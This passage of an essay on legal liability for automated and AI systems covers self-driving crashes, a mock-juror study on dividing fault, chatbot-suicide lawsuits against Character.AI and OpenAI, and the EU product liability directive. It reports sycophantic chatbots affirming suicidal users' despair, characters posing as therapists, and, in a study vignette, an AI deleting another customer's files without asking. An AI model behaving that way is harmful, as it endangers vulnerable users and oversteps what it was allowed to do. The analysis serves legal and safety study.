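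Elish's idea fits Vasquez only in part. She had little influence over how the software classified pedestrians or when it braked, but she could have watched the road. Hart asked whether the workman throwing slates could have taken the precaution, and for those few seconds Vasquez plainly could have. It would be much harder to blame a supervisor who had watched attentively for three hours and then let her mind wander. Vasquez would deserve some blame even if Uber had run its tests perfectly, but that does not reduce the blame due to people at Uber. The stronger complaint is that none of them faced charges for arranging the work so that a single distracted person could cause a death.

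### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida case reached a civil jury, which could divide the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Despite its name, Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

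Tesla put all the blame on McGee. It said he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had a design defect, a flaw in the whole product line, because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They also said Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. McGee testified that he had trusted it too much.

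Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and the court divides the compensation in those proportions. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury put the total loss at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* lists this as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

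Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. McGee's share would have been about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay, and he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Each percentage point of fault that a jury shifts from a carmaker to a driver may therefore reduce what the victims receive. Any fault it assigns to the victims reduces their compensation directly. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial and a jury had found her 20 per cent at fault for crossing where she did, the family would have lost a fifth of the award.

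Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. It moved for a new trial, arguing that the verdict was contrary to Florida law and common sense and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom denied the motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now on appeal in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

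The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court in a July brief to throw out the verdict, objecting to a duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Learned Hand rejected a similar argument in the case of the tugs without radios. The objection to the punitive damages may be more promising. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want them limited to three times the compensatory damages if the verdict survives. That limit would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

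One verdict doesn't show how juries usually decide such cases, and many similar cases against Tesla ended in dismissal or a settlement before trial, according to Fortune (2025). Still, the jury's division of fault seems more sensible than the outcome in Tempe. McGee did something obviously dangerous, and the jury assigned him most of the fault, but it could also hold Tesla responsible for making that kind of mistake more likely.

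### Britain's answer: decide beforehand who is driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. The government can authorise a driving feature only if the feature can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. They still have other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts.

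The company behind the feature has to keep the car driving safely and legally. Regulators can fine the company, require changes or withdraw the authorisation, and the Act makes it a crime for the company to give regulators false safety information. An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. It makes the car's insurer pay an injured person first, then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove whether the software or its designer was at fault.

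The immunity ends if the car asks the user-in-charge to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed, so they may read a book but not fall asleep. Users could again be blamed for some crashes they had little chance of preventing if regulators approve a warning that is too short for someone absorbed in a book to understand the traffic around them. Ten seconds may be plenty on an empty motorway but far too short at a complicated junction.

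Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity, because both were using systems that needed constant supervision. The Act leaves the driver responsible in such cars, including most cars with automated steering on British roads. But it prohibits marketing that could confuse drivers into thinking a car can safely drive itself when it cannot. That addresses one of the main complaints about Autopilot. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

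### Where mock jurors move the machine's share

The Florida jury could divide fault only between McGee and Tesla, because a car's software is not a legal person. Some jurors may still think a machine is partly to blame, and they then have to assign its share to someone else. The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues tested who receives that share when the machine is a generative AI system instead of a car.

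Each of the study's 199 American participants received two of four invented cases, each with a loss of $100,000. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the system deletes old files without asking, and most of them belong to a shopkeeper who shares the server. The shopkeeper had ignored two emails about backing up his data. In another case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The company trains the system on the file, strangers get it to reproduce long passages, and the friend loses his book deal.

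The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the system could not be held legally at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks on both cases (36 per cent) put some fault on the AI in at least one case. This was most common in the two cases where the company's product had contributed to the loss. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used in daily life were hardly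 more likely to blame the AI.

The researchers used two measures of where the AI's share went. For the absolute measure, they assumed that the deployer should take all of it, so any increase for the victim or user counts as a leak. For the proportional measure, they assumed that everyone's share should grow by the same factor, so only increases beyond that count. Both measures exclude very small differences.

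Three participants first gave identical answers about the leaked novel, assigning 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but their second answers were quite different. The last column shows what the author would receive if the user had no money and each defendant owed only its own share.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leak | Proportional leak | Author receives |
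|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points | $30,000 |

P167 moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 removed the AI and multiplied the other shares by 100/85, which raised the deployer's from 40 per cent to 47. P033 raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by ten, and lowered the deployer's. Proportional scaling would have given the victim 11.8 per cent and the user 41.2. P033's figures were 13.2 and 3.8 points higher, a total of 17.

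Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 usable answers, counting each person's answer on each case separately. By the absolute measure, fault leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of these, or 73 per cent. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 per cent. (The second calculation leaves out two answers that had given the AI all the fault.)

The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, much as an employer answers for its staff. Someone who rejects that view could accept P099's answer. When American law reassigns the share of a party that cannot pay, it usually scales up the other shares in the same way. The 27 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that some people shift blame towards victims and users for no obvious reason. But the absolute measure is a better guide to the money at stake, since the author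 loses $8,000 if P099's division replaces P167's.

The study has no comparison group that answered twice without learning anything new, so some of the changes may be second thoughts. With 95 answers, the 27 per cent could easily be off by nine points in either direction. The participants all had university degrees and experience of online studies, and they read one-paragraph stories alone. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, which might correct the problem or make it worse.

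### What other experiments found

Psychologists had already studied how people blame machines, with mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty systems. The Tempe crash was close to the second case, since the software and the driver both failed.

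A 2021 experiment by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado seems to show the opposite, because participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Bertram Malle and colleagues also found in 2015 that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because both experiments compared a machine with a person in the same position, whereas Awad's 2020 experiment had the two share the task. People may hold machines to a high standard and still blame the human when there is one in the car.

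Malle's 2014 theory of blame also helps to explain how people divide fault. It holds that when harm is unintentional, people consider whether someone had a duty to prevent it and whether they could have done so. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants usually divided fault in line with the theory. In 84 per cent of comparisons, the party to which more of these conditions applied received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58 per cent if the shares were shuffled at random. But two parties in the same position received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. Jurors may therefore be fairly good at deciding who was more at fault but poor at deciding by how much. In the Tesla case, each percentage point of fault was worth about $1.3 million in compensation.

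Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked in 2023 who should pay when machines cause harm, and participants expected developers to pay more than users. This seems at odds with the tendency to shift fault towards users. Perhaps people separate fault from payment. They may think that the editor who uploaded the novel was more careless than the AI company, but that the company should pay because it has the money and profits from the product.

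Joint and several liability would allow this outcome, because it lets a victim collect the full award from any defendant who was partly at fault. On P033's figures, the author could collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000, and the company would have to try to recover the user's share. Nguyen and colleagues propose applying this rule wherever both the deployer and the user of a generative AI system were careless.

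The third phase showed little sign that participants invented fault for a rich company to make sure the victim got paid, as critics might fear jurors would. Participants who learned about rules with a sharp cut-off, such as joint and several liability, moved across the cut-off in ten of 258 answers, compared with three of 131 among those who learned only about rules without a cut-off. But some of the changes look suspicious. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, the threshold at which it would have to pay everyone's share, and justified this by assuming a promise about data safety that was not in the story.

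The proposal would also not help victims when the machine's share of the fault shifts to them. In 23 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the fault shifted only to the victim, and a victim's own share is deducted from the award. In the few states that still bar claims by anyone even slightly at fault, a victim found one percent at fault would receive nothing.

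## Chatbots and suicide: duties to users known to be at risk

Tesla could predict that some drivers would stop watching the road, but it could not know that George McGee was about to drop his phone. A chatbot company, by contrast, may have a written record of a particular user telling its product that he wants to die. Bereaved families in the United States are now suing chatbot companies. Their cases raise the question of what a company owes a user who has told its chatbot that he is in danger, when perhaps no human has read the message.

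### How a long conversation can go wrong

A chatbot's language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far. Developers train the model partly on people's ratings of its replies, and people tend to rate replies highly when the replies agree with them. The resulting tendency to flatter and agree is called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update had made the model too sycophantic.

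Suppose a user writes that his family would be happier without him. A good reply would be kind but would not agree, whereas a sycophantic reply would treat the thought as an insight. His next message may be bleaker, and the model then bases its reply on both messages and its own agreement with the first. Some chatbots also store details from earlier conversations, so the pattern can resume the next day. A model can similarly elaborate on a belief supplied by a deluded user.

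Developers train models to interrupt this pattern, usually by referring the user to a crisis line such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of this training may "degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

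Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable throughout. Suppose each reply to a distressed user has a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. Over 20 replies, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. Over 3,000 replies, which a daily user could receive in a few months, it is about 95 per cent.

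Tests that use single questions cannot detect this problem. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that all three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, but their responses varied when a high-risk question was slightly less direct. Evidence from patients is still limited. In 2026, researchers at Aarhus University reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 who had possibly been harmed by chatbots, mostly through worsening delusions. That is probably an undercount, because staff record only what patients happen to mention, but the notes cannot show that a chatbot caused the deterioration.

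OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best figures on how many users are at risk. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder applied this to roughly 800 million weekly users and arrived at 1.2 million people. At that scale, harm is clearly foreseeable. If only one in 1,000 of those people received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 1,200 people a week. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since suicidal people use popular products like everyone else.

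OpenAI also reported that clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated test scored the new version as complying with the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another about the quality of an answer only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

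### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, when he was 14, Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. It was then rated suitable for 12-year-olds. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within months and came to believe he was in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He also talked to a character described as a licensed therapist. His parents sent him to a real therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleges that moments earlier he asked the *Game of Thrones* character what would happen if he "could come home right now", and that its reply encouraged him to do so.

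That last exchange did not mention suicide, so a filter for explicit words would have missed it. Garcia alleges that her son had discussed suicide with the characters earlier, but a safeguard would have had to connect those conversations with the last one to recognize the risk.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. She held that the app was a product, and therefore subject to strict product liability, to the extent that the claims arose from its design and not from the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering.

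The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why the comparison was sound. Critics disagreed, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling mistaken. The critics have a reasonable point, since a person reading a chatbot's account of Stoicism learns ideas from it just as they would from a book. But a finding that the output is speech would not necessarily end such a case, because a company's failure to check a child's age is not speech.

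Character.AI settled the case before it reached a verdict (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The company had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, which suggests that it could have taken this precaution earlier.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the San Francisco cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for ordinary purposes and that it became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked the themes of his conversations, and that the company could have stopped the conversations, as it does when users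 ask for copyrighted material.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company's answer to the lawsuit cited his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT. OpenAI also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life.

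The hundred referrals support both sides. They show that the safeguards often worked as OpenAI intended. But if a boy is still describing his despair to a company's chatbot after it has referred him to a hotline 100 times, the company has good evidence that referrals are not enough for him.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. According to Fortune, they allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Five of the eight cases described in a motion to combine them concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Rules that protect only children would not have covered the three adults who died.

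In February 2026, a California court ordered that twelve ChatGPT cases be handled together. Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court approved a team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases and the lawyers were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

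One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, without being prompted, led him into conversations that presented life as suffering. His family alleges that after he raised the idea of suicide, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. The case may be an important test of OpenAI's newer safeguards, because he died six months after the company announced them.

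States have sued too, beginning with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other users its products were safe when they were not, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. They also describe sycophancy as a way to keep users engaged. A state suing over misleading claims may not have to prove why a particular person died, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

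### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies to products, not services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agrees, the families can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a product, they can argue instead that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits.

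The classification also affects what evidence a jury may hear. In California, a plaintiff claiming negligence generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was careless, because allowing this might discourage companies from making improvements. A plaintiff claiming strict product liability can use the improvement to show that a safer design was feasible. The clinicians' comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o could therefore be more useful to the families if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

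Conway's distinction between design and ideas is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a car or a social media feed. A reply that romanticises death expresses an idea, but the training that made such a reply likely was a design choice. Developers may object that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular line of code, but as with autonomous weapons, this objection is weak when a company can measure how often each version of its model gives bad answers.

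OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. That defence seems a poor fit for ChatGPT's replies, because no other user posted them.

### Whether disclosure creates a duty

American law generally does not require people to rescue strangers. A woman who overhears a man in a café say he wants to die may legally leave without speaking to him, even if we think badly of her for it. The law does impose a duty to act when the parties have a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and its patient.

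In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to church counsellors. They had counselled a young man who had survived a suicide attempt, and after his death his parents argued that the church should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The court held that knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. It also worried that such a duty would discourage people from seeking help, an argument OpenAI could make too.

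The families have a good reply, because they allege that ChatGPT made things worse, not merely that it failed to help. Conway drew a similar distinction in Garcia's case. She found no authority for a duty based on custody or control of Sewell, but held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Under Florida law, the company therefore had to reduce the risk or take precautions. A company that owes this duty to all its users owes more care to a user who has disclosed a danger, just as the employer in *Paris v Stepney* owed more to a worker he knew to be blind in one eye.

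Goodin's argument from vulnerability supports the same conclusion. A user who has told only ChatGPT about his plans depends on it in a way he does not depend on the woman in the café, and OpenAI built the product he confided in.

It is less clear whether a company "knows" what its users disclose, since software may flag a message as a sign of suicide risk without any employee reading it. Companies could avoid responsibility by employing no reviewers if only human knowledge counted, or by switching off the detector if any flag counted. Asking what a reasonable company would have known avoids both problems, because a company with 1.2 million suicidal users a week has an obvious reason to look for them.

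Employees sometimes do know of a risk. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims and families sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter, whose account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Later lawsuits allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities, which OpenAI disputes (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). In another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These cases may not settle what companies owe to suicidal users because, as a federal judge noted in a different case against OpenAI, the company may have known different things about the risk of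 self-harm and the risk of harm to others (Daily Journal).

### Whether suicide breaks the causal chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free and deliberate act for which nobody else was liable. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California court allowed an exception where someone's negligence had left a person unable to control a suicidal impulse. Applying that test to a chatbot would require a jury to decide how much control a teenager had over the impulse just before he died, and even a psychiatrist who had treated him might not know.

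A better approach is to ask whether suicide was the very danger the defendant had a duty to guard against. The House of Lords did this in *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999). Police officers knew that a man in their custody might try to kill himself and failed to take a simple precaution. The police argued that he was of sound mind and that his choice had caused his death. The Lords held that his choice could not be a defence, because that would make the duty to protect him worthless. But they halved the damages to reflect his share of responsibility.

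The same reasoning would defeat much of OpenAI's defence that Raine misused ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported that the company's usage policies prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. But a company that trains its model to respond to suicidal users evidently expects them to break this rule. A jury could still treat the breach as fault by the victim and reduce the award. Some mock jurors shifted a machine's share of the fault to the victim for no obvious reason, and jurors could easily do the same to a suicidal user. Halving the damages seems much too harsh for a 14-year-old who had fallen in love with a fictional character.

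The families must also prove that the conversations contributed to the deaths. Under the eggshell-skull rule, Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat his parents' claim, but, like the abuse in Kaley's case, they make causation harder to prove. A complete transcript will help more than the usual evidence in such cases because a jury can see whether his plans became more definite after particular replies, though not what he was hearing from everyone else.

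### What reasonable care would require

The least intrusive precautions change only the chatbot's replies. A company can train its model not to endorse hopelessness or present death as noble, test it in conversations thousands of messages long, and delay release if it fails. It can do this without collecting more information about users or alerting anyone else. The same measures also help adults and people who have never stated a plan. If the allegations about GPT-4o are true, the failure to take these precautions is the strongest part of the families' case.

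Other precautions have more serious costs.

| Precaution | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking ages | Gives children stricter safeguards | Adults may have to show identification or a face scan |
| Carrying warning signs between conversations | Detects a danger that no single conversation reveals | The company keeps a record of a user's worst moments |
| Ending the conversation | Stops further harmful replies | May leave the user alone at a dangerous time |
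| Alerting a parent or chosen contact | Brings in someone who can visit | The contact may be part of the problem |
| Alerting the police | Can reach someone in immediate danger | False alarms, and users who stop confiding |

OpenAI now carries some warning signs from one conversation to the next in what it calls safety summaries. In September 2025 it announced plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). In August 2025 it said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy.

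If companies alerted the police automatically, they would raise a great many false alarms. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the 1.2 million users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 798.8 million. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and almost 8 million wrongly, so only 12 per cent of its alarms would be right. Even with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week, for example because they were writing a novel or were worried about a friend. Most of the people it flagged correctly would not be about to attempt suicide either.

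Human reviewers could reduce these errors, but they would be reading the private conversations of millions of people. Users who learned of this might stop mentioning suicide, which would make them harder to help. Police contact can also frighten or endanger a person in crisis. OpenAI's reluctance to call the police therefore seems right for most adults, but hard to defend when a trained reviewer has concluded that an attempt is imminent.

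A stronger duty is reasonable for children. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), two school counsellors had heard that a 13-year-old girl intended to kill herself. They asked her about it, she denied it, and they did not tell her parents. After she died, Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors with notice of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, such as warning a parent. The court considered a telephone call a small burden compared with a child's life. A chatbot company may not know who the child's parents are, so it could warn them only if someone had already linked a parent's account. The duty would also need an exception for children whose parents abuse them.

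Ending a conversation is the hardest precaution to judge. It would be sensible if the model kept producing harmful replies, but a user may be talking to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. A better design would stop discussing the dangerous subject, keep offering company and help the user reach a person, without presenting the chatbot as a substitute for one.

### Help for many and harm to a few

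Chatbots seem to help some distressed people. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, people with depression who used it for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. Clinicians helped design Therabot and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised products. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The survey covered only students who had chosen to use Replika and could not include anyone who had died.

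In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Companies might argue that these benefits outweigh a small number of deaths, but an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon shows a limit to such arguments. A technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and in severe pain, but freeing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thought we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. If he is right, the convenience of faster homework cannot justify a child's death, however many children benefit from it.

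Benefits to other suicidal users are different, because their lives are also at stake. Suppose that among a million distressed users, a chatbot prevents 30 deaths and contributes to ten. Banning all conversation about suicide would avoid the ten deaths but cause 30 others, which is a strong reason against a ban. Suppose also that better safeguards in long conversations would prevent eight of the ten deaths, and that the chatbot would still prevent 29 of the 30. The company cannot defend leaving out these safeguards by pointing to the 30 people it already helps, since it could still help nearly all of them.

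The defence that some deaths are statistically expected is weaker still once a user has described his plans for suicide. The company can then identify him as a likely victim, as Meta might identify a teenager from records of late-night scrolling, so it cannot reasonably tell his parents that his death was one of the expected losses.

### A therapist, a bartender and a bridge

A therapist agrees to treat a patient, is paid for skilled care and may have to break a confidence to prevent serious harm. Most chatbot companies have not agreed to treat anyone, and they may have a million suicidal users, far more than any therapist could see. Holding every chatbot to a therapist's standard would probably lead companies to block all conversation about distress. But the comparison is fair for a product that presents itself as a therapist, as some Character.AI characters allegedly did. A company that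 attracts users by offering a therapist's attention should accept more of a therapist's duties.

A bridge authority knows roughly how many people die by suicide at its bridge each year but usually cannot identify them beforehand. It can install a barrier that protects everyone. Barriers matter because suicidal crises often pass. In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden followed 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and about 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Safeguards built into a model work in much the same way, and companies owe them to everyone. The comparison fails once a user has disclosed a plan, because a chatbot, unlike a bridge, replies to that user.

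Once a user has disclosed that they are at risk, the company's position is closest to a bartender's. A bartender can see that a customer is drunk and controls what he serves next, though he is not responsible for curing the customer's alcoholism. Many American states make bars liable for serving people who are visibly drunk. California mostly does not, but it makes an exception for obviously intoxicated minors, much as some stronger duty might be owed to children who use chatbots. A chatbot company likewise should stop supplying replies that deepen a user's depression, though it need not cure the depression. The analogy is imperfect because another reply may help the user, whereas another drink can only make the customer drunker.

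### Companion-chatbot laws

New York and California have made some of these duties law. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship. Their operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general enforces the law.

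California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. That wording probably includes ChatGPT, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a child, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

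The duty to protect children applies only if the operator knows their age, so a company that avoids finding out may escape it. The reminders may also do little for users who already know they are talking to a machine and confide in it for that reason. Both states' laws rely heavily on crisis referrals, which OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 times. California's law leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that makes every required referral can still be negligent in what its chatbot writes afterward.

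## The European Union's product liability directive: strict liability for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. In San Francisco, by contrast, the families suing OpenAI still have to persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a product.

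The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) corrected this date by one day. Software already on sale by then stays under the old law unless an update or the program's own learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

Suppose that in 2027 a Lithuanian hospital starts using an American company's program to rank referral letters by urgency. The program keeps learning from the hospital's records. Many patients who miss appointments never come back for a diagnosis, so they rarely appear in the records as urgent cases, and the program learns to rank them low. A woman with failing kidneys has missed two appointments because she was too ill to travel. She waits eleven weeks for a specialist and needs dialysis for the rest of her life.

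### Who can be liable

Her claim is against the company, as the program's manufacturer. That term covers anyone who develops a product, has it developed or sells it under their own name. If the company built its program around another developer's defective model, she can sue either of them for the full amount. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules suit physical goods better than software, since a non-EU company that sells cloud access directly to European customers may have no importer.

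The hospital is not on the list, but it would count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the program or altered the program enough to change its risks. Otherwise she would have to sue the hospital under ordinary Lithuanian law. Volunteers who write open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for defects in that code.

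The company owes the patient the full amount even if a nurse should have spotted the mistake, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. Colorado's act would instead divide the loss according to fault. An injured person's own fault can reduce the award, so the company might argue that the patient was partly to blame for missing her appointments. That argument should fail if her illness kept her at home.

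### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect and must take all circumstances into account.

One of these is a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines is not a defence here, whatever it shows about blame. California has also barred companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The manufacturer is also liable for later defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the product remains under its control.

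The directive also takes users' predictable mistakes into account in judging whether a product is defective. The recitals mention children and machine operators who lose concentration. They also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An instruction in the manual to check every ranking would therefore not protect the company from liability if nurses predictably stop checking. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case made a similar argument about inattentive drivers.

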